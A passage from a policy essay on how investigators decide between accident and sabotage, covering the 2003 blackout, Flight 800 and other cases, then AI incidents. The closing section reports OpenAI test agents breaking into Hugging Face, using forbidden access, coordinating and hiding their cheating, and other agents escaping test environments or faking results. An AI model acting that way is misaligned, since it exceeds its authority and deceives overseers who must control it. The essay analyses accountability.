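The cautious version fits the security group's evidence better, because the group had not read the logs. The engineers' evidence justifies more confidence, because they could explain each major step in Ohio without an attacker and had physical evidence that power lines had touched trees. Together, the evidence from the two inquiries makes it very unlikely that anyone planned the blackout, but it does not rule out that someone deliberately stalled the alarm program.

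News headlines dropped the distinction between finding no evidence of sabotage and ruling it out, as they had after Flight 587. Krebs's (2003) article was titled *Hackers Did Not Cause Blackout*, though it opened with the more careful statement that there was no evidence hackers had done it. The iTnews headline, *Malware not a factor in Aug. 14 blackout* (2004), was just as definite.

The group did find that an attack would have been possible. Some companies controlled access to their systems loosely, were slow or careless in installing software updates, and ran services they did not need. Control networks designed to be isolated had since been linked to other systems, and some of these links led to the internet. Thirteen of the task force's 46 recommendations dealt with physical and computer security, including one to improve companies' ability to investigate their own computer failures.

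The engineers sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Poor understanding of the system.** FirstEnergy had not studied how easily voltage could collapse around Cleveland and Akron, and the regional reliability council had not checked its work.
- **Poor awareness on the day.** FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had failed or that their grid was in trouble.
- **Poor tree trimming.** Trees shut down three of FirstEnergy's major lines and a smaller one.
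- **Poor support from outside.** MISO and its neighbour PJM, which coordinated the grid farther east, did not diagnose the problem in time to help.

The Government of Canada's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) explains that the first group is missing from the interim report because the engineers had not finished the voltage studies by November. NERC also revised its list of broken standards, dropping two of the six violations in the interim report and adding three, for a total of seven. FirstEnergy was responsible for four, MISO for two, and MISO and PJM shared the last. The standards were voluntary, so NERC could not punish anyone for breaking them.

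### How good a model was it?

The task force's best feature was that it could investigate the blackout as a possible accident and a possible attack at the same time, without giving either priority. The engineers did not have to wait for the police to finish, and the security group could use what the engineers learned. Neither group had to defend its own public account of the cause.

Cooperation was also much easier than after Flight 800. The blackout left no bodies to identify or wreckage to guard, and investigators could copy most of the evidence, as investigators in Spain later could. Officials doubted from the first hour that terrorists were responsible, and investigators never had a suspect.

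The physical security team considered whether an employee might have attacked the control systems. If it had found signs of such an attack, detectives would have had to keep that evidence from the industry engineers who were helping the investigation. They might also have wanted to delay publication of the task force's 12 September timeline of the blackout. The task force's published procedures had no rule for who would take over in that case, or who would decide.

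The people in charge also had interests in the result. Abraham belonged to an administration that wanted Congress to pass an energy bill, and the task force's most important recommendation was that Congress pass the reliability provisions in two pending energy bills. Those provisions would give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose chairman sat on the task force, power to approve the standards. The two countries' nuclear regulators led the group that assessed the plants they regulated, and the group included the chief executive of Bruce Power, whose reactors had lost their connection to the grid.

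The NTSB also relies on experts from companies involved in an accident, but does not let them decide the cause. In the blackout investigation, however, executives from affected power companies sat on the working groups that drafted the conclusions. NERC's position was even more awkward, because its staff helped run an investigation in which the engineers concluded that some of NERC's standards were too vague and that it was not independent of the companies it oversaw. The task force published this criticism, which suggests that NERC did not control the findings.

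Critics at the time were more interested in blame than in sabotage. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, the interim report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy. Some commenters on that report complained that the task force had not examined every factor. The task force replied that carrying out its recommendations would "address all remaining issues", which did not answer the complaint.

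Several commenters, including Anthony Alexander of FirstEnergy, asked whether competition in the electricity market contributed to the blackout. FirstEnergy had an obvious reason to point to the market rather than the trees near its power lines, but a Canadian union and a group of independent engineers raised the question too. The task force recommended that someone else study it. That may have been wise, since the regulators on the task force had helped create that market, but it left a possible underlying cause outside the main inquiry.

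These conflicts of interest mattered less to the search for sabotage. President Bush had ruled out terrorism on the first night, so finding an attack would have embarrassed the government that was paying for half the investigation. But the task force could not easily have made up the finding that power lines had touched trees. Regulators in Ohio, Michigan and New York also studied the blackout, and the engineers used their reports.

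Members of the electric system group wanted a permanent arrangement for future blackouts, so that the two governments would not have to set one up during an emergency. They cited NASA, which had created a standing procedure after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and used it immediately after losing *Columbia* in 2003. After the blackout, 13 days passed before the three working groups were even announced.

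## What does it cost to name a cause too early or too late?

While the cause of a disaster is unknown, officials must decide whether to investigate a possible crime, whether to protect people against another attack, and whether to announce what or who was responsible. They often treat these as one decision. After Flight 587 crashed, officials in New York closed the bridges without naming a cause, and closing a bridge for two hours does much less harm than a false accusation.

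### How likely does an attack have to be?

A simple rule from decision theory shows why the answers can differ. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, when officials act as if there had been an attack and it was an accident. Let M be the loss from a missed attack, when they fail to act and it was deliberate. If the probability of an attack is p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected loss of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

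p > F / (F + M)

The numbers below are illustrative. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so the units can differ from row to row.

| Decision | F | M | Threshold | With a 30 per cent chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for evidence of a crime | 1 | 9 | 10% | Search |
| Tighten airport security for a week | 1 | 4 | 20% | Tighten it |
| Publicly accuse someone | 4 | 1 | 80% | Do not accuse |

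If the probability of an attack is 30 per cent, failing to search has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for searching. Accusing someone has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for keeping quiet. An official with this evidence should therefore send out detectives but not name a culprit.

M covers only the harm that the decision could prevent. For a criminal search, M excludes the deaths that have already occurred but includes the harm from another attack by the same people, which the search may stop. An accusation usually prevents much less harm, since detectives can pursue a suspect without naming him publicly.

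Officials can apply the same rule to accidents. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone bombed an airliner, there may be a 70 per cent chance that every aircraft of that type has a dangerous fault. The government can guard airports and inspect fuel tanks in the same week.

### Waiting for better evidence

The rule assumes that officials must decide now. Suppose they are 85 per cent sure of a culprit, just above the threshold for an accusation, and a laboratory will settle the question tomorrow. Accusing him today has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. If the loss from a day's silence is only 0.05, they should wait. In general, officials should wait for evidence that will settle the matter if the loss from waiting is smaller than the expected loss from the best choice available today, which is 0.6 in this case.

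A criminal search can rarely wait in this way, because witnesses forget and sea water washes away explosive residue. Searching also produces the evidence officials need before they can responsibly accuse anyone. But waiting helps only if evidence is actually coming and could change the decision.

### Was a 10 per cent chance enough for the FBI?

Schiliro argued in his written statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that an aggressive investigation had to begin immediately if there was any chance, "whether it was 10 percent or 90 percent", that the destruction of Flight 800 was criminal.

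With plausible numbers he was right, though only barely if the chance of an attack was 10 per cent. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) estimated that losing a full 747 would cost society at least $1.2 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the criminal search cost $40 million and had a one-in-three chance of stopping any attackers from destroying another airliner. M would then be $400 million, and the threshold would be 40 / (40 + 400), or about 9 per cent.

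That calculation justifies starting the search, but the FBI had to keep reassessing whether to continue as evidence came in. Marx, the NTSB metallurgist, told the senators that the bomb and missile theories became unreasonable between late September and November 1996, once most of the wreckage was in the hangar and showed no blast damage. In the earlier Bayesian example, that evidence lowered the probability of a bomb or missile from 50 to 3 per cent for someone who began with even odds, too low to continue, but only from 90 to 21 per cent for someone who began nearly sure. Agents who had spent July listening to missile experts could therefore have wanted, in good faith, to continue long after the metallurgists had lost interest.

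Schiliro's argument also applies only to searching. Banning the NTSB's cameras and trying to keep the ATF report from the safety investigators were separate decisions with their own drawbacks, and neither would have helped much to catch a terrorist.

He also asked the senators to imagine that the FBI had relied on cursory examinations and later learned that it had missed a sophisticated crime. The bureau would have deserved "harsh criticism", he said. He was right, but missing a crime would hurt the FBI as well as the public. An agency that expects to be blamed for missing a bomb, but not for a delay in repairing someone else's fuel tanks, will tend to keep a criminal case open too long.

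### Security first, fuel tanks later

Eight days after Flight 800 crashed, President Clinton announced the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore. Because of the crash, Clinton asked it to address security first and report within 45 days. According to the commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), Congress provided more than $400 million in October 1996 for explosives detectors and other security measures. By February 1997, the FAA had ordered 54 advanced detection systems and received the money for 114 new bomb-sniffing dog teams.

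Learmount pointed out at the time that the evidence had not confirmed sabotage. But the programme did not depend entirely on Flight 800. Government Executive's *Aviation Safety Steps* (1996) reports that Gore also cited a plot to attack airliners and continuing trouble with Iraq. The commission wanted the government to assess the danger from missiles whether or not one had hit this aircraft, because missiles had brought down airliners elsewhere. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1998) credits the early suspicion of terrorism with drawing attention to real weaknesses, so the false alarm may have hastened some useful spending.

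The fuel tanks got much slower treatment.

| Date | Hazard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1996 | Attack | Clinton announces the Gore Commission |
| 9 September 1996 | Attack | The commission makes 20 security recommendations |
| October 1996 | Attack | Congress provides more than $400 million |
| 13 December 1996 | Fuel tanks | The NTSB asks the FAA to stop airliners flying with explosive vapour in their tanks |
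| 3 April 1997 | Fuel tanks | The FAA asks for comments but proposes no rule |
| 18 November 1997 | Attack | The FBI suspends its criminal investigation |
| 7 May 2001 | Fuel tanks | The FAA orders manufacturers to show that their designs keep ignition sources out of tanks |
| 23 November 2005 | Fuel tanks | The FAA proposes limits on flammable vapour |
| 21 July 2008 | Fuel tanks | The FAA publishes the final rule |

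Buying detectors is quicker than redesigning aircraft, and the NTSB acknowledged in its December 1996 letter that design changes would take time. It therefore marked one recommendation as urgent and asked for changes in how airlines operated their existing aircraft. For example, crews could fill the centre tank from cooler tanks on the ground, or make less use of the air conditioning units beneath it. In a test flight that August, those units had heated the fuel by about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, while the expected rise in TWA's handbook was 10 to 20 degrees.

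The FAA never required these changes in the years that followed. In 2000 it concluded that cooling parked aircraft with air from the ground would reduce the danger, but it only encouraged airlines to do so. A later survey found one airline that had switched completely. In July 2005 Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's acting chairman, complained that tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996 and that the FAA had "done almost nothing" about the urgent recommendation (Claims Journal, 2005).

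The 2008 rule required airlines to fit about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing aircraft with systems to reduce the risk of fuel tank explosions, most likely by feeding nitrogen into the tank so the vapour could not burn. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) noted that airlines had another nine years to finish the work.

### How much of the delay was the FBI's fault?

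Senator Strom Thurmond worried that the FBI's conduct might have "unnecessarily postponed corrective measures". Grassley asked Vita, who had little reason to protect the FBI, whether its methods had prolonged the search for the cause. Vita said it would be unfair to claim this without knowing what information the bureau had.

Judging by the dates, the FBI's criminal investigation accounts for little of the delay before the final rule. The NTSB sent its recommendations while investigators were still considering whether a bomb or missile had ignited the tank. The criminal investigation remained active for another 11 months, about 8 per cent of the 11 years and 7 months between the recommendations and the rule.

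The FAA's objections were also much older than the crash. It had proposed nitrogen systems in 1974 and later withdrew the plan. An industry association had estimated that they would cost $19 billion by 1996. The FAA's *Fuel Tank Ignition Prevention Measures* (1997) mentioned the possible bomb or missile, but the reasons it gave for hesitating were cost and a long-standing belief that the best protection was to keep sparks out of tanks. The FAA kept to that approach in *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001). An advisory committee then rejected nitrogen on cost grounds again, over the NTSB's protests, according to FlightGlobal. By then the FBI had been out of the case for years. The FAA eventually changed its mind because seven years of research had made the technology "vastly cheaper than originally thought" and because new ignition hazards had emerged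 that manufacturers' reviews had missed.

The FBI may have contributed indirectly to the delay. The unresolved suspicion of a bomb made it easier to treat the tank as someone else's responsibility, and the NTSB could not quote ATF in support. Even if this caused the full 11-month delay, the expected harm was small. The FAA estimated that the rule would prevent one or two accidents in 35 years, so delaying it by 11 months would create roughly a 3 to 5 per cent chance of one more accident. That is still a serious risk to impose on passengers, but most of the delay has other explanations.

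A safer tank would also have protected aircraft against some bombs. In November 1989 a small bomb exploded on Avianca Flight 203 in Colombia. It was too weak to break up the aircraft, but it punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour inside. The FAA later listed that bombing among the explosions that a safer tank would have prevented. Making the vapour harmless would therefore have been a good precaution whether Flight 800 was destroyed by an accident or by a small bomb.

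### The explosion in Bangkok

On 3 March 2001 a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded at its gate in Bangkok, about half an hour before Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra was due to board it. A flight attendant died. The next day Thaksin said an explosive device was "the only thing that it could definitely be", according to the Taipei Times (2001).

Officials agreed that it was a bomb but described three different ones. One of Thaksin's advisers believed it was white phosphorus. According to The Daily Star (2001), the defence minister said it was C-4, a military plastic explosive, and put the amount at "just a quarter of a pound". Aviation Week's *Rush to Judgment?* reported that Thai officials seemed to favour a homemade device. The airline offered an $11,000 reward for information about the culprits.

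The danger was in the nearly empty centre tank. It held about 80 kilograms of leftover fuel, the day was hot, and the air conditioning units beneath it had been running since the aircraft landed. Airline officials made an understandable mistake. They reasoned that a parked aircraft could not explode by itself with its engines off, and they ruled out burning fuel because the full tanks in the wings looked intact.

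The Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee of Thailand's *Aircraft Accident Report, Thai Airways International Company Limited, Boeing Company 737-400, HS-TDC* (2001) describes how investigators corrected the error. Thai bomb specialists and American investigators found no pitting, gas washing or petalling, and the FBI's laboratory found no explosive residue. The explosion on the cockpit recording sounded like those in the centre tanks of Flight 800 and the Philippine Airlines 737, and unlike the test explosions from the Flight 800 investigation. The probable cause was a fuel tank explosion, most likely because a pump containing metal shavings had been running without enough fuel to cover it.

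When Fullbrook reported that the evidence pointed to the tank, investigators said they were still pursuing both theories. The investigators had much better evidence than the ministers, but they were more careful.

Some of the government's response was reasonable even though it was wrong about the cause. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Thai politics on Colombian path?*, Thaksin got armed bodyguards, an armoured car and the use of an air force plane. These were cheap precautions for a prime minister who might have been a target. But police were also looking for drug traffickers and business rivals who might have wanted him dead. Some of the suspected traffickers operated from Burma, whose troops had clashed with Thailand's the month before. Publicly accusing one of them would have been much more dangerous than adding security, because it could have started a quarrel with Burma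 when the actual cause was a faulty pump.

Meanwhile, the airline told crews to use ground-supplied air where possible and keep the centre tank at least half full. These precautions were close to those the NTSB had been urging the FAA to adopt since 1996.

### Madrid and Atlanta

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, three days before a general election. That afternoon Ángel Acebes, the interior minister, said he had no doubt that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible. The same day, Spain's diplomats persuaded the United Nations Security Council to name ETA in a resolution.

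Suspecting ETA was reasonable. Less than two weeks earlier, police had stopped two of its members driving a van with about half a tonne of explosives towards Madrid. The president of the Basque regional government also blamed ETA that morning. But within hours police had found detonators and a recording of verses from the Koran in another van, near a station on the bombers' route. Acebes disclosed this that evening but still called ETA the main suspect. On 13 March police arrested several men in a case that led to an Islamist cell.

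Crowds gathered outside the ruling party's offices that night and accused the government of lying. The party had led the polls but lost the election the next day. The economist José Montalvo compared the results with the votes of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the bombings, and concluded that the attack had changed the outcome. His method cannot separate anger at the false attribution from the effect of the attack or of Spain's unpopular part in the Iraq war. The government had a motive to prefer ETA as the culprit, since an Islamist attack would remind voters of that war. In 2007 a Spanish court convicted 21 people and found no evidence that ETA was involved, after some politicians and newspapers had suggested for years that it was.

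On 27 July 1996, ten days after Flight 800 crashed, Richard Jewell, a security guard at the Atlanta Olympics, noticed a suspicious backpack and helped to move people away. The bomb inside killed one woman and injured more than 100 people. Three days later the *Atlanta Journal* reported that the FBI suspected Jewell, who was innocent, of planting it.

The FBI had good reason to investigate Jewell, since the person who finds a bomb may have planted it. Agents persuaded him to give an interview by pretending it was for a training film. They searched his home while reporters camped outside, and prosecutors did not clear him until October, 88 days after the newspaper had named him as a suspect. The real bomber, Eric Rudolph, attacked three more places and killed a police officer before investigators identified him. Nobody has shown that investigators would have caught Rudolph sooner if they had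 ignored Jewell.

The FBI never announced that Jewell was guilty. Jewell won settlements from several news organisations, but in 2011 a Georgia court rejected his estate's claim against the Atlanta newspaper because its reports that the FBI suspected him had been substantially true when it printed them. A leaked suspicion can do nearly as much harm as an official accusation, so investigators working at a 10 per cent threshold need to keep their suspects' names secret.

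### Blame when the culprit may be a country

The threshold rule treats the attacker as a fact to discover, but attackers can plan around the chance of getting caught. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem mainly for cyberattacks.

In *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) modelled a victim deciding whether to blame a suspected attacker. Blame works only if the victim can make a convincing case and has some way to punish the attacker. The victim may therefore do better to tolerate an attack than to make an accusation it cannot back up. In the model, an accident or a mischievous third party can also lead two countries into a conflict when they would otherwise have stayed at peace.

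*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers and unreliable evidence about which of them was responsible. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more. The others are then less likely to be blamed, so they become more aggressive too.

Better evidence usually helps the defender. Deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it misses some attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But demanding too much certainty before accusing anyone can weaken deterrence, because attackers learn that they can escape punishment by leaving a little doubt. This is a reason to keep the threshold for an accusation below 100 per cent certainty.

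Both models are mathematical and assume rational players. Neither measures what happens to public trust when a government blames the wrong party. The models also fit foreign governments better than a lone bomber, who may not care about retaliation.

### Is it safer to say nothing?

Several experiments have tested how correcting a statement affects trust. *The Corrections Dilemma: Media Retractions Increase Belief Accuracy But Decrease Trust* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that people learned the truth from a correction but trusted the news outlet less for having made one.

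Officials can reduce this harm by sounding less certain at the start. In *Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, which was either confident or admitted uncertainty. After reading conflicting information, those who had seen the confident version lost more trust in the government. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure lowered trust only slightly. Neither experiment involved a terrorist attack, after which people may be less patient with a careful answer.

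Officials who stay silent have nothing to correct later, but people keep looking for an explanation while they wait. After Flight 800, the government withheld the CIA's account of the streaks of light witnesses reported for months, while the missile theory spread. During the 2003 blackout, Canadian ministers would have done better to admit that they did not know the cause, but saying nothing would have left people wondering whether they were under attack.

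The danger was much more obvious in Southport, England, where a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class on 29 July 2024. Police said he had been born in Cardiff but did not name him because of his age. A false name spread online with the claim that he was an asylum seeker, and rioters attacked a mosque in the town the next evening. A judge allowed reporters to name him on 1 August, but the riots continued in other towns for several days, so either the correction came too late or many rioters did not care about it. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded in 2025 that the lack of official information had allowed false claims to spread.

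When a car drove into a crowd of football supporters in Liverpool in May 2025, the same police force announced within hours that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the area. Later that evening it said it was not treating the incident as terrorism. The police had given people enough information to reject the most likely rumours without claiming to know the man's motive. No riots followed, although a single case cannot show that the faster statement prevented them.

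## Who would lead if the cause of an AI incident were unknown?

On 13 November 2026 the American air traffic control system failed, and the authorities stopped flights nationwide for longer than at any time since September 2001. Many people suspected that artificial intelligence (AI) was the cause. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, thought AI was unlikely to have been the direct cause, and blamed the technology companies for the public's disbelief.

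If an AI system had been involved, officials would have had to ask whether someone had attacked the network and also whether the system had acted on anyone's instructions.

### Three causes that can combine

In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task, for example by deleting the wrong files. In autonomous behaviour, the system pursues a harmful course that nobody told it to take. Autonomous behaviour is mainly a worry with agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision.

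These causes can combine. A criminal may direct an agent at one target, and the agent may go on to others that he never mentioned. An act that looks autonomous may result from sabotage of the model's training data months earlier. An agent may also break its instructions only because its operator switched off a safeguard. Someone may therefore be at fault even if investigators find that nobody ordered the harm.

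Whether an incident counts as a malfunction or as autonomous behaviour depends partly on how people describe it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent need not have malicious intent and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority, which an engineer could fairly call a malfunction. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a software fault may affect one installation, while a tendency acquired in training is present in every copy of the model.

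| Record | What it can help to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for the harm | The developer, and the customer if there is one |
| Account and payment data | Who gave the instructions, and whether the account was stolen | The developer or a cloud company |
| Logs of the agent's actions and reasoning | Where it departed from its task | The developer. The victim sees only what happened on its own computers |
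| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and with which safeguards | The developer |
| Training history | Whether the model learned the behaviour, or someone planted it | The developer |
| Alerts and staff messages | What people knew, and when | The developer or the customer |

The main exception is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer may have no record of what a particular user did with it.

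### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know which model had powered the agents, but it described an "attacker" who was either misusing a commercial model or running an open-weight one.

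That guess was reasonable but wrong. Hugging Face had excellent evidence of what had happened on its own servers but almost none about who, if anyone, had ordered it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company learned only the following week that the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and the agents had gone looking for the answers to the test. According to sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

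Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together the longer story, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access, but does not shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff advise that the test need not stop |
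| 5–7 July | Another alert reveals a serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI makes partial fixes and resumes the work |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, then stops training and running them |
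| 29 July | OpenAI finds one last version still running |

Since then, the dispute has been over whether to blame the agents or the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both gaps in the company's safeguards and "misalignment", meaning that the models' behaviour had diverged from what their developers wanted. Nguyen and colleagues reject calling the agents rogue. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it".

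They are right that the ignored alerts are evidence about OpenAI's management, whatever the agents did. But human decisions explain only why the agents had the opportunity, not why about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to share what they had found, or why some tried to hide their cheating. A safety investigator needs to explain both the agents' behavior and the staff's failure to act, because better alarms would not remove the tendency to cheat, and staff would still be responsible for responding to alarms if the model behaved better.

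Misuse by an outsider was a real possibility in July, though it is now unlikely because nobody has produced evidence that a person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI did most of the work. A victim of that campaign would have seen much the same thing as Hugging Face, a fast, sustained intrusion plainly carried out by software. Anthropic could connect the attacks to people because it held the accounts and the prompts.

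RAND built a crisis exercise, Robot Insurgency, around this uncertainty. People playing senior American national security officials had to respond to a destructive cyberattack before they knew whether a foreign state or AI agents were behind it. According to RAND's report, the players had trouble settling on a strategy without knowing who or what was responsible. This makes sense, because a government can threaten a foreign state with retaliation but has to find rogue agents and switch them off. An exercise tests only how people reason about invented facts, but Hugging Face's five days of uncertainty suggest that this scenario was realistic.

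### Which agencies could step in?

No American agency has default priority over AI incidents the way the NTSB does over most transport accidents. Several agencies have powers that depend on the cause or the setting.

| Who | What brings them in | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | A suspected crime | Its case may end if no person intended the harm |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A cyber incident, especially on federal networks | It mostly advises private companies and cannot order a developer to stop a model |
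| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | It looks for violations of consumer law, not technical causes |
| Sector regulators | Harm in their own industry, such as aviation or medicine | They may lack authority over the company that built the model |
| State attorneys general | Violations of state law | Many can investigate at once, with no lead among them |

The closest thing to a rule on leadership is a 2016 presidential directive on significant cyber incidents. It put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of pursuing the attacker. It assigned the Department of Homeland Security, whose cyber branch later became CISA, to help the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate intelligence. It did not assign anyone to find out why a developer's software had attacked someone without orders.

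The FBI's position is the least certain. According to Alston & Bird, a person who knowingly broke in as the agents did would clearly have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law generally requires intentional access, and the agents are not people. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), asks whether a company could be liable when the "actor" is its autonomous agent. It is also about Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

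The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* asks what happened to the report to law enforcement once OpenAI came forward. Identifying OpenAI made it less clear that there was a criminal, whereas a bombing is still a crime after police identify the bomb's owner.

The FTC did not need a criminal suspect to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the subpoenas in mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites a source of Curi's who said each demand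 was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards, and the agency planned to make top executives testify.

The request for marketing materials shows the FTC's basis for investigating. The agency can determine whether a company kept its promises to customers without deciding whether the model or the staff caused the harm, which is an advantage while the cause is unknown. But the FTC could also win a settlement and close its case with the cause still unexplained, much as the FBI could close its case after Flight 800.

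The states moved faster. By late August, 15 attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in California, Montana and Florida, and one by a Senate subcommittee. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House added a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Having an intelligence chief in charge makes sense if the incident was a foreign attack, but is odd if it was a badly supervised test in San Francisco.

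### What companies have to report

California has the most specific reporting duty in force in the United States. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

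The narrow definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody would usually qualify only under this last category. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 20 July, so if the incident qualified, the company's report was due by 4 August. OpenAI would have had to judge for itself whether the incident qualified.

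The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". That duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under an accompanying voluntary code, a first report is due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The July 2026 amendment left the reporting duty in place but postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

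The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself, so it is closer to a technical investigator than any American agency is. It has no authority over criminal cases, which the member states handle.

A reporting duty helps only with incidents the developer has noticed and chosen to classify as reportable. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May without the company's knowledge. No reporting deadline could have helped during those four months.

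*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

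Those evaluators could help a lot on the first day of an incident because they would already know the models and the people. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would also take effect almost immediately, although most of the draft would take 18 months to do so. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the three for who would lead an inquiry after an incident or when the FBI could take over.

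SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Victims would no longer need to prove that someone at the company meant to harm them. But the rule would give developers a reason to blame an outsider. At present, a company benefits from saying that the agent acted by itself, because that makes a criminal charge harder. Under SAFE, it might benefit more from saying that a hacker caused the action. In both cases, the developer would hold most of the evidence.

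### An NTSB for AI

After the Hugging Face break-in, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in The Guardian for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. They wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument at length.

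The proposed agency could compel documents and testimony, inspect the systems involved and bring in outside specialists. It would investigate only when clear triggers were met, limit each investigation to the incident and protect some confidential information. The proposal would also give one agency priority to avoid duplication.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models and study the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal reporting system because the public databases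 of AI incidents are too patchy for the government to rely on. Writing in Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to make reporting mandatory.

Workload is a weak objection. The NTSB handles thousands of cases a year, so 44 would not overwhelm a new agency, though companies may have many more undisclosed cases.

A small public body investigating an AI incident would need the developer's engineers and perhaps its computers. OpenAI's own investigation involved more than seven billion logs and millions of hours of computing on specialised chips, according to Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*. The NTSB also needs outside expertise, which it gets through its party system, but it can usually draw on an airline, a manufacturer and a union that disagree with one another. When an agent escapes from a laboratory's internal test, the developer may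 be the only party with the technical knowledge to challenge or confirm its own account.

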